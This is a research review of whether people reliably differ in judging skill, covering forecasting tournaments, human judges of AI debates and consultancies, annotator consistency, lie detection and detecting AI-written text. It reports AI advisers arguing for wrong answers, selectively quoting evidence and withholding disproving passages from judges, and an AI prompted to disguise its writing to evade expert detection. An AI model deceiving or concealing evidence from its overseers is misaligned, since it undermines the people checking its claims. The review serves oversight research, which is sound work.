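Superforecasters worked much harder than regular teams. Mellers and colleagues found that they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, and answered 95 questions compared with 61. Updating alone seems unlikely to explain their success, because frequent updating helps most when news arrives late, and their lead over trained teams was largest in the first week, when they scored 0.25 to the teams' 0.40 (lower is better). However, they may also have researched their first forecasts more.

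Effort may itself be a lasting trait. Atanasov and Himmelstein's *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) analysed 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. When each person's questions were split randomly into two halves, how often they updated their forecasts in one half had a correlation of 0.98 with how often they did so in the other. Frequent updaters also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.32. Making smaller updates was more strongly correlated with accuracy than updating often.

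A track record therefore reflects diligence as well as ability. This doesn't matter to an organisation that wants accurate forecasts and can let people return to a question as often as they like. It may matter in AI oversight if an evaluator reads a claim once and gives a verdict, because someone who became a top forecaster by checking the news every morning would have less opportunity to use that habit. Mellers and colleagues concluded in a 2015 paper that their project had partly discovered and partly created its superforecasters.

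### Consistency among ordinary forecasters

Forecasters outside the elite teams provide a better test of whether selection works by itself. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Its main analysis left out the superforecasters. The forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardised scores within each question.

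Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people rank across different questions, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect consistency. People who did well on yes/no questions also tended to do well on questions with several possible answers, and the same held across regions of the world and across short and long questions. The researchers concluded that one underlying dimension explained most of the pattern.

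After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Forecasters had attempted 15 of those questions on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups differed by an average of 0.54 in standardised score. This gap is about half the typical spread of scores on a single question, but nearly two standard deviations of forecasters' overall averages, which vary much less (standard deviation 0.29). A fairly short record was enough to separate two large groups for two years, though separating the very best forecaster from the tenth best is harder.

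Some of this consistency came from the experiment itself. Forecasters who worked in teams or received training had better scores, and many stayed in the same condition for both years, so a mediocre forecaster in a good team would have looked consistently able. Together, teamwork and training accounted for roughly 12 percent of the variation in accuracy, judging by the correlations that Mellers and colleagues report. But the forecasters Atanasov and Himmelstein studied all worked alone, and their accuracy on one random half of their questions still had a correlation of about 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half, with around 21 questions in each half.

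Consistency looks weaker from one season to the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' positions on the project's leaderboards correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, where participants traded on outcomes and researchers ranked them by earnings, the correlations were lower, at 0.25 and 0.18.

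There are at least two likely reasons why these correlations are lower. Random halves of a record come from the same months, so a forecaster who was unusually busy or keen that year will show it in both halves. The leaderboards also gave people the median score on any question they skipped, which pulled those who skipped many towards the middle. The season-to-season figures are closer to the right comparison for an organisation that wants to know how this year's best evaluators will do next year. At a correlation of 0.4, people keep less than half of their apparent lead.

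Bad luck can also lead to a poor score on a single question despite good judgement. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals.

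### A track record compared with tests of ability

A new forecaster has no track record, so an organisation has to begin with something else. The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers tests of intelligence, open-mindedness and political knowledge, all of which modestly predicted accuracy. The strongest single intelligence measure, a test of completing visual patterns, had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that this correlation fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which they thought could mean that practice partly makes up for differences in ability.

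*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) measured how quickly a forecaster's track record becomes a better predictor of accuracy than such tests. The data came from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which randomly assigned participants to research groups so that no group could gain an advantage by attracting better recruits.

The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions, and the main analysis covered 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. They had spent an average of 51 minutes on 106 test items covering reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The second season, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and took a shorter test of 36 items.

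The researchers put the questions in the order in which their answers became known. They estimated each person's skill from the first 10, then the first 20, and so on, and used the estimates to predict accuracy on later questions. They compared three ways of estimating skill:

- a simple average of accuracy, standardised within each question;
- a hierarchical model that allowed for the difficulty of the question and for how long before the outcome someone made the forecast, since late forecasts are easier;
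- an item response model that made similar allowances.

Before any questions had resolved, test scores and demographic details explained 14 percent of the differences between forecasters in the first season and 11 percent in the second. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did in both seasons. After 80 questions in the first season, the model using item response estimates explained 57 percent of the differences, the hierarchical version 41 percent and the simple average 34 percent. After 200 questions in the second season, the figures were 53, 48 and 41 percent.

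These results support choosing people by record, but "past performance" included how active people had been as well as how accurate. In the first season, until about 40 questions had resolved, the best predictor was the number of forecasts someone had made. Past performance was therefore a better early predictor than intelligence tests partly because it reflected enthusiasm. Among the second season's paid workers, whose activity varied much less, estimated skill was the most important part of the record from the start. The second season is therefore the better guide for an organisation whose evaluators all do similar amounts of work.

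The figures of 57 and 53 percent also come from models that combined the record with test scores and demographics. They refer to estimated lasting differences between people, after the model has removed much of the chance variation, so they don't measure how much of next month's raw scores a manager could predict.

A typical participant had also answered only a small share of the resolved questions. First-season volunteers answered 14 of the 188 questions on average, so a typical volunteer would have answered only one or two of the first 20 to resolve, although some answered many more. The paid workers answered about 55 of 398, so a typical worker would have answered roughly 28 of 200 resolved questions.

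Himmelstein and colleagues found that the more elaborate methods had a smaller advantage when tested on questions not used to fit the models. The item response and hierarchical models did about equally well, and both beat the simple average. The hierarchical model ran in seconds, while the item response model could take an hour or more. Adjusting for difficulty and timing seems worthwhile, but there is less reason to use a more complex method. The choice of method mattered even less when the researchers used the estimates to combine many people's forecasts.

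### Looking for skill in an hour

The Good Judgment Project needed a tournament season of about nine months to identify its first superforecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour alternative that combines cognitive tests with real forecasting questions. The cognitive tests include measures of sensitivity to base rates (how common something is to begin with) and Bayesian reasoning (how far someone changes a probability in response to new evidence). Both measures predicted forecasting accuracy even among people with similar scores on traditional intelligence tests.

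The test explained 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of 0.87. That is much higher than the correlations of 0.15 to 0.30 that individual tests of numeracy and reasoning usually have with accuracy in the studies Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed. A combination of tests can predict accuracy much better than any single test, and this combination includes some actual forecasting. But measured accuracy also includes luck, which no test can predict, so the 75 percent figure is more plausible for variance in underlying skill than for variance in real tournament scores.

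The top 20 percent of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter would have turned away a third of the people who had already proved themselves over many months. The test looks more useful for shortlisting candidates than for making the final choice.

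In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the testing time further. An adaptive test chooses each new question based on the person's earlier answers, as some university admissions tests do. Someone who has failed several easy questions will probably fail a hard one, so asking it would reveal little. Merkle and colleagues applied the idea to whole tests, treating each one as a single question.

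They first gave many tests to a sample of people to measure how difficult each test was and how well it separated people of different ability. For scores between the lowest and highest possible, their model has the same form as the two-parameter item response formula, but it predicts a person's score on a whole test, from 0 to 1, rather than the chance of answering one question correctly. For example, if every test has a discrimination of 1, an average person (ability 0) and a good one (ability 1) have expected scores of 0.50 and 0.73 on a test with a difficulty of 0. On a test with a difficulty of −3, their expected scores are 0.95 and 0.98, so this test would do little to distinguish them, although it could still identify someone very weak. After each test, the procedure updates its estimate of the person's ability and selects the remaining test that should make the estimate most precise.

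The first study had 170 participants, recruited on Facebook, who took the tests and forecast 15 questions. The second had more than 1,000. Merkle and colleagues report that tests selected using one dataset were closely related to forecasting accuracy in the other, and that adapting the sequence of tests saved time. Their model treats forecasting proficiency as a single number, an assumption they call "surely incorrect" but useful for producing one prediction per person.

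The general method may be more useful for AI oversight than these particular tests. An organisation could look for short tasks that predict who judges AI claims well, but it would need a reliable record of such judgements to check the tasks against. The forecasting researchers had years of tournament results for this purpose.

### Volunteers, short horizons and clear answers

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were not typical of the general population. All had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly two-thirds had postgraduate training, and 83 percent were men. On a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, they scored almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had also volunteered to spend their spare time predicting events such as sovereign debt downgrades. Intelligence tends to look less important in a group with a narrow range of ability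 than it would in the general population. But the forecasters' motivation may have varied more than employees' does, which would make a record of past activity look more important.

The second season that Himmelstein and colleagues studied partly addresses this concern. Only 11 percent of its paid workers had a bachelor's degree, yet lasting differences in accuracy still appeared. The correlation between accuracy in the first and second halves of the questions was 0.54 among the paid workers and 0.36 among the volunteers. The paid workers had each answered more questions, which probably made their scores more reliable.

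Most questions also concerned the near future. In the Good Judgment Project, they stayed open for about 100 days on average and 418 days at most. Kokotajlo notes that in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away. Past scores cannot identify good long-range forecasters if nobody can do much better than chance at that range.

The tournaments also had clear rules for deciding who was right. One question defined a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Forecasters saw their scores whenever a question closed, so they could learn from their mistakes, whereas an evaluator who checks an AI system's reasoning may never find out whether a verdict was correct. Forecasters also had weeks to gather evidence, and nobody had written the questions to mislead them. The tournaments did not measure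 how well anyone can reach a verdict while one side argues skilfully for the wrong answer, as a judge in a debate must.

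## Do people differ reliably in how well they judge AI claims?

The closest evidence about AI oversight comes from experiments in which people judge debates and consultancies on questions whose answers the researchers know. The researchers designed these experiments to compare procedures, not judges. Most judges gave between one and a few dozen verdicts, so luck strongly influenced individual scores.

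### The best judges at New York University

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the 2023 NYU study, had 19 participants who served as both judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. The questions were about science fiction stories the debaters had read and the judge had not. Judges learned about a story only from the debaters' arguments and short quotations the software marked as genuine.

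Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of the 154 debates between humans and 74 percent of the 96 consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. The top two judges together judged 36 of the human debates and were right in all of them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90 percent of the time.

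Luck alone could produce some of this pattern. Suppose that every judge had a true accuracy of 84 percent and judged ten debates. The chance of getting at least nine right would be

10 × 0.84⁹ × 0.16 + 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.33 + 0.17 ≈ 0.51

About half of these equally able judges would therefore reach 90 percent, but that share depends heavily on how many debates each one judged. If all 19 participants had judged equally often, each would have judged about eight debates. A judge would then need a perfect record to reach 90 percent, and only 25 percent of equally able judges would have one. In fact, some participants worked much faster than others, so the figure for the top half means little without knowing how many debates each score is based on.

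The two perfect records are harder to explain by luck. Two judges with a true accuracy of 84 percent would get all 36 of their debates right about 0.2 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers singled out this pair after seeing the scores. But if eight judges, all 84 percent accurate, had each judged 18 debates, which would account for nearly all of the 154, two or more of them would have perfect records only about 4 percent of the time, so some real difference in skill seems likely.

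Even so, the two judges were probably lucky in the questions they got. The debaters sometimes thought that the official answer was debatable or wrong, and the researchers used their ratings to estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5 percent. A judge at that level would get 36 questions in a row right about 6 percent of the time. The researchers add that the true maximum may be higher, since participants could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had intended.

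The NYU team's statistical model gives a rough idea of how much judges differed. It measures skill in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In human debates the average judge had log-odds of 1.8, and the variance between judges was 0.2. So a typical judge was right about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for a judge one standard deviation above the average and 79 percent for a judge one standard deviation below it.

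A difference of that size would be useful but hard to detect in a short record. If each judge had eight debates, only about one-sixth of the variation in their scores would reflect lasting differences. The best guess for a judge who scored 13 points above average would be that they are about 2 points better than average. With 21 debates, the share would rise to about a third, so scores from two such records for the same judges should have a correlation of about 0.34. For the Good Judgment Project's solo forecasters, the correlation between two halves of their records was about 0.74, with a similar number of questions in each half. Part of the gap is because a right-or-wrong verdict contains less information than a series of probabilities. The estimate of 0.2 is also very uncertain with so few judges, and the true variance could be close to zero or several times larger.

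The same people judged debates for up to seven months, so the data could show whether the best judges stayed the best, but the model combines each judge's verdicts from the whole period. Participants also learned the correct answer after every debate and met to discuss the ones that had gone wrong, so practice may explain some of the differences between them.

Some errors were due to the honest debater or the question rather than the judge. The researchers reviewed the human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer and often found more than one cause. In 38 percent of these debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46 percent, the honest debater failed to make good use of important evidence, and in 13 percent, the question itself was faulty.

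### Why judges vary more in consultancy

In the NYU model, judges differed much more when they questioned a single AI adviser. The variance specific to AI consultancy was 2.8, on top of the 0.2 for general skill. Taken literally, this means that a judge one standard deviation above average was right about 97 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for a judge one standard deviation below. These figures come from only 76 consultancies, or about four per participant, so they are very imprecise.

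A large difference between judges is plausible because some may have become good at exposing GPT-4, which was unconvincing in this experiment when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right answer. The group's feedback sessions produced advice on questioning consultants, such as asking for quotations from parts of the story they had not yet covered. For AI debaters and consultants, the advice included asking for a summary of the whole story. Participants already had plenty of practice judging human debates but were still learning how to question an AI system. If this explains the result, the judges differed in a skill specific to working with AI, and perhaps to GPT-4.

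*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also found that judges varied more in consultancy than in debate. The study used the same kind of story, with AI systems as the experts. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted each argument 16 times, and a model imitating the judge picked the most persuasive draft. Human judges were right in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies.

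The extra variation came almost entirely from consultancies in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer. When the adviser argued for the right answer, judges varied about as much as they did in debate. Khan and colleagues read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the adviser to reveal key evidence. Often the adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the disproving passages, so the outcome depends less on the judge's ability to ask for them.

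Chance would also produce some of the extra variation. Each judge had about 23 debates but only about 11 consultancies with a misleading adviser. If every judge had the same true accuracy, 88 percent in debates and 65 percent against a misleading adviser, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points in debates and 14 points in the misleading consultancies.

Khan and colleagues also screened their judges. They recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform, and after a test kept 21 who agreed with other annotators and explained their verdicts well. They deliberately didn't use the correct answers to choose. The screening probably reduced the differences between the remaining judges, at least if the people they dropped were worse. Testing the nine rejected candidates on the same debates would show whether agreement and good explanations can identify accurate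 judges.

Data from this experiment are better suited to a retest than data from the NYU study. Judges gave 2,362 verdicts during five weeks of trials and then 953 in the main test, or roughly 110 and 45 each. They received no feedback after their initial training, which limits the effect of learning. The published comparison of judges describes how widely their scores varied, but not whether the same people led in both phases. A high correlation between the phases would be good evidence of lasting skill, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the researchers changed the debaters' models and instructions several times during the trials.

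### Prior beliefs and COVID-19 claims

Judges rarely have opinions about an obscure story, but they have opinions about many of the subjects on which people consult AI. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. One of the claims they judged was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. (The team also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.)

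Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true. They then questioned either one GPT-4o adviser or two that argued opposite sides, and gave a second verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64 | 71 | 63 | 56 |
| Sceptical | 62 | 69 | 59 | 64 |

People with mainstream views on COVID-19 were barely more accurate than sceptics at the start, so people's general opinions about it were a poor guide to how well they judged specific claims. Debate helped both groups by the same amount. Consultancy made the mainstream judges worse, and they did 15 points better after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics this gap was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. A direct test of whether the gap differed between the groups was also inconclusive (p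 = 0.13), so debate's advantage over consultancy may not be larger for people with mainstream views.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has another weakness. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Debate's overall advantage of 10 points may be partly due to this selection and to practice. The selected judges were not much better informed, since they were right 63 percent of the time before the debates, compared with 61 percent for the whole group before the consultancies. But they may have been better at weighing arguments.

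Asking judges for a verdict before and after the AI's arguments helps separate what they already know from how well they use AI advice. When the adviser in a consultancy correctly contradicted a judge's wrong initial answer, mainstream judges switched to the right answer 78 percent of the time and sceptics 72 percent. When the adviser wrongly contradicted a correct initial answer, mainstream judges gave up that answer 61 percent of the time and sceptics 39 percent.

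If a switch to the right answer counts as a hit and a switch to the wrong one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5 for mainstream judges and 0.9 for sceptics. These figures are calculated from percentages based on 40 to 76 sessions each, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is somewhat better that mainstream judges were more willing than sceptics to change their minds, whether or not the adviser was right.

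People who readily accept an AI system's advice will score well on a test in which the system is usually right. To find out who can resist bad advice, an organisation has to include enough of it in the test.

Rahman and colleagues included a term for each judge's tendency to be right in their statistical models, to account for repeated verdicts from the same person when comparing the two belief groups. Judges in the debate phase completed about nine sessions each on average. If every judge had a true accuracy of 70 percent, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so many judges would appear to differ by more than the two groups did.

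### One verdict from each person

Carro and colleagues (2026) used 507 human judges across all conditions, many more than the earlier studies, and a newer AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. After consultancy, it was about 50 percent.

This is useful evidence about debate, but a single verdict from each person cannot show whether some judges are better than others. If everyone has a 58 percent chance of being right, about 58 of every 100 verdicts will be correct. The same is true if 58 percent of people are always right and the rest are always wrong. Only repeated verdicts from the same people can distinguish the two cases.

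The table compares the four experiments. The last column gives the standard deviation that individual scores would have if all the judges in a study were equally able and judged the same number of debates.

| Study | Human judges | Debates per judge | Accuracy in debate | Spread from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 19 | about 8 | 84% | 13 points |
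| Khan and colleagues | 21 | about 23 | 88% | 7 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 | about 9 | 70% | 15 points |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 in all conditions | 1 | 58% | 49 points |

The NYU model suggests that judges' true accuracy in human debates has a standard deviation of about 5 points. In all four studies, differences of that size would be smaller than the differences due to luck. The main results therefore don't establish that some people are consistently better at judging AI claims, but they also give little reason to think that everyone is equally good.

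Even without a track record, a judge's confidence gives some indication of accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61 percent of verdicts were correct in the combined sample of people who had read a debate on the subject. Among the most confident 28 percent of these verdicts, 75 percent were correct. In Khan and colleagues' debates where judges only read the transcript, judges were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of debates, and they were right in 94 percent of those.

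An organisation could use confidence to select verdicts instead of people. But when each person gives only one verdict, selecting confident verdicts also means selecting confident people. Carro and colleagues' data therefore cannot show whether confident people are better judges or whether most people are more accurate when they feel sure. In the first case, an organisation should look for those people, and in the second, it could keep everyone and send the cases they are unsure about to someone else.

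AI judges are easier to compare because researchers can show each of them the same long series of debates. Carro and colleagues prepared 200 debates for this purpose. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after it read them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent. The final gap of about 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models did much better than the human judges, but the models probably already knew many of the facts.

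A similar test of people would take time but seems feasible. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so 200 of them would take each judge about 37 hours. At $16 an hour, roughly what the team paid for its screening survey, that is about $590 per judge. Researchers could give every judge the same debates in two halves, a few months apart, and compare each judge's accuracy on the two. They would need enough topics unfamiliar to the judges, since a person who judges several debates on a topic becomes familiar with it.

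### Consistency is different from accuracy

Another way to look for lasting differences is to check whether people agree with themselves. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflects real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two collections of human ratings for cases where one person rated the same or very similar material more than once. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

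In PRISM, where people rated AI responses, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the figure was 37 percent. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

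Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether annotators' traits could predict who would be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation, although small effects remain possible. Annotators also differed about as much after accounting for these traits as before. This suggests that an organisation cannot use such traits to find consistent annotators and would have to measure consistency directly. But PluriHarms contained only about seven closely matched pairs per annotator. If the measure of inconsistency relied on similarly few comparisons, much of it would be noise, which no trait could predict.

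In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators also scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistency biases judgements of harm downwards. The limits of the scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who scores nearly everything above 85 has no room to differ by 15 points, and so would count as consistent even without thinking carefully about any of the requests.

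None of these figures measures accuracy. Annotators can be perfectly consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other because they apply different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

Inconsistency limits how accurate an evaluator can be on factual claims. If an evaluator judges the same claim true once and false another time, one of those verdicts must be wrong. Someone who judges a set of claims twice and changes their verdict on 20 percent of them must therefore be wrong in at least 10 percent of all their verdicts on that set. An organisation can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers, provided that the evaluator has learned nothing relevant in between. Perfect consistency shows very little about accuracy, because an evaluator who approves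 every claim without reading it is also perfectly consistent.

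## What do lie detection and other detection tasks show about individual skill?

Psychologists who study lie detection have found almost no lasting differences in skill between people, whereas forecasters keep much of their rank from one set of questions to the next. Although all the liars in the lie detection studies were human, the results may in one respect be a better guide to AI oversight than forecasting, because both lie detection and oversight require people to decide whether to believe someone who may be trying to mislead them.

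### How alike are lie-catchers?

In a typical lie detection experiment, a judge watches short recordings of strangers and labels each one as lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2 and a bias towards believing people.

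That average could conceal a few excellent judges. In 2008 the same two psychologists looked for them in 247 samples containing more than 12,000 people. Science News' *Lie defectives* explains that they estimated how much judges would differ on an infinitely long test, where luck would cancel out. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If every judge has a 54 percent chance of being right about each of 20 statements, luck alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.
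2. The part of the spread due to luck shrinks as the test gets longer, but the part due to ability does not. With n statements and an average accuracy of p, observed variance = lasting variance + p(1 − p)/n.
3. Comparing results across many studies therefore makes it possible to separate the two parts and remove the one due to luck.

After accounting for chance, judges' accuracy at detecting lies had a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point, so a judge two standard deviations above the average would be right at most 56 percent of the time. The best individual scores were about 75 percent, no higher than luck would produce. If 50 equally able people each judge 20 statements, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of them will score 75 percent or more.

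*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises two other checks from the 2008 analysis. The first found a correlation of −0.09 between people's ability to recognise lies and their ability to recognise truths, though people who can tell the two apart should be able to do both. The second was Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency that was 0.88 for the Good Judgment Project's forecasters.

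| What was measured | Estimated alpha |
|---|---|
| How accurate a judge is | 0.13 |
| How readily a judge believes people | 0.43 |
| How easily judges can tell whether a speaker is lying | 0.67 |
| How honest a speaker seems, lying or not | 0.75 |

On a test of 20 statements, an alpha of 0.13 would imply lasting differences in accuracy of about 4 points, which is more than the other estimate allows. Both figures are small compared with the 11 points due to luck.

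The outcome depended more on the speaker than on the judge. Judges believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not. So unless all judges see the same speakers, a judge's record in this task mostly reflects which speakers that judge saw.

To bring out differences between judges, Law and colleagues asked 123 English-speaking students to judge 12 recordings of people speaking German, so that the students could not rely on the words. They gave 117 German speakers a similar test in their own language. Neither group showed lasting differences in accuracy between judges. With only 12 recordings, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the first experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. But its result agrees with the much larger pool of earlier studies.

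### Are there exceptional lie-catchers?

One objection is that many of these studies used students, who had little at stake when they lied and no experience of catching liars. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman had reported that a minority of therapists were good at spotting lies about feelings, and some police officers at spotting lies about crimes. O'Sullivan told Science News that people do differ "if you pick your subjects appropriately". In another study, she and her colleagues found that experienced officers caught high-stakes lies by real suspects far more often than low-stakes lies by students.

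In Bond and DePaulo's data, a substantial minority of the judges had professional experience of detecting lies, but they were no more accurate than the other judges. Judges also did no better when the liars had strong reasons to succeed, as crime suspects do.

The pooled data cannot rule out the narrower claim that exceptional lie-catchers exist but are very rare. If one person in a thousand could judge 85 percent of statements correctly and everyone else 54 percent, the standard deviation of ability would still be just under 1 percentage point.

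Finding people who are unusually good at detecting lies would take repeated testing, because in a large search many people will pass a single test by luck. Suppose 10,000 people with no special skill judge 20 statements each, and the pass mark is 80 percent. About 150 will pass, and about two of those will pass a second test of the same length. Gary Bond (2008), in *Deception Detection Expertise*, tested students and law enforcement staff on videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80 percent accurate in their first assessment. Two such people could be valuable to a police force, but an organisation that needs hundreds of evaluators could not rely on finding enough.

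The argument over the evidence became bitter. Charles Bond, who co-wrote the large analyses, accused Ekman and O'Sullivan of handling one study incompetently and suppressing data in another. In *Scoring and reporting*, they rejected the charges, which they said rested on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript.

Skill may also last on some kinds of material but not others. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) describes five experiments in which university students judged recordings in two sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly reliable when the recordings showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they might have done wrong, but did not correlate significantly between sessions when the recordings showed adults giving true or invented accounts.

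The researchers found that the speakers' age, the interview style and the kind of lie did not explain why performance was reliable in some cases but not others. Even where performance was reliable, the students found the lies hard to detect. An organisation could likewise find that its evaluators' rankings are stable on one type of AI output and close to random on a similar one, with no obvious way to predict which.

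### Weak clues leave little room for skill

There are two common explanations for why people are bad at detecting lies. They may look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, or there may be few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares these explanations using the lens model, which treats a judgement as a chain from the truth to visible cues and from the cues to a verdict. Leaving out a term for anything the measured cues miss, the model's standard equation is

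accuracy = G × R_e × R_s

Accuracy here is the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth. R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth, R_s how consistently the judge follows the cues, and G how closely the judge's use of the cues matches their actual predictive value. None of the three can exceed 1, so even a perfect judge's accuracy cannot be higher than R_e.

The meta-analysis found that people detect lies poorly mainly because the available cues are only weakly related to lying. People's use of cues closely matched how those cues related to actual lying. They associated lying with seeming incompetent or ambivalent, and made little use of eye contact, although they said they relied on it.

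This could also explain why judges are so alike in accuracy. For example, one judge might use the cues perfectly (G and R_s both 1) and another fairly well (both 0.8). Half the statements are lies, and each judge calls half of all the statements lies. If the cues are weak, with R_e at 0.2, the two judges will be right 60 and 56 percent of the time. If R_e is 0.9, they will be right 95 and 79 percent of the time. The same difference in skill produces a gap of about 4 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

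However, strong cues do not guarantee a large gap between judges. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) told judges whether each speaker had an incentive to lie, in an experiment where incentives strongly predicted who lied, and the judges were almost perfectly accurate. When everyone can use a cue that good, selecting judges adds little accuracy. Selection should help most when strong cues exist but only some people can use them.

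### Spotting articles written by AI

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to read articles of fewer than 1,000 words and decide whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Each set of 60 contained 30 articles from publications such as *National Geographic* and 30 AI-written articles with the same titles.

Four people who had never used AI, or did not use it for writing, flagged 57 percent of the AI articles as AI-written but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. One of them used AI daily for other purposes. A fifth person, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect.

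The researchers then recruited ten more people who had editing or writing backgrounds and often used AI. The recruits first took a test of five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where four of them reached the required 90 percent. Someone guessing would pass the short test 19 percent of the time, so two of the ten might have passed it by luck, but it is practically impossible to pass the full test that way.

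Six of the ten frequent ChatGPT users failed to qualify, although the paper's title attributes skill to frequent use. Experience helped identify promising candidates, and the test then showed which of them were good.

The five experts then judged four new sets of articles, which measure their skill more fairly than the set used to choose them. The table gives each expert's accuracy, calculated from the share of AI articles they caught and the share of human articles they wrongly flagged. For the AI articles in the last column, the researchers told the AI system to avoid the signs that the experts said they looked for.

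| Expert | GPT-4o (selection test) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 48% |
| 4 | 92% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The five experts averaged 95 percent on the selection test and 92 and 95 percent on the next two sets, so their scores regressed very little toward the mean. Nobody told them which articles they had misjudged, so they were not learning from corrections. But their ranking was not stable. Expert 3 had perfect accuracy on the second set and was close to guessing by the fourth. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

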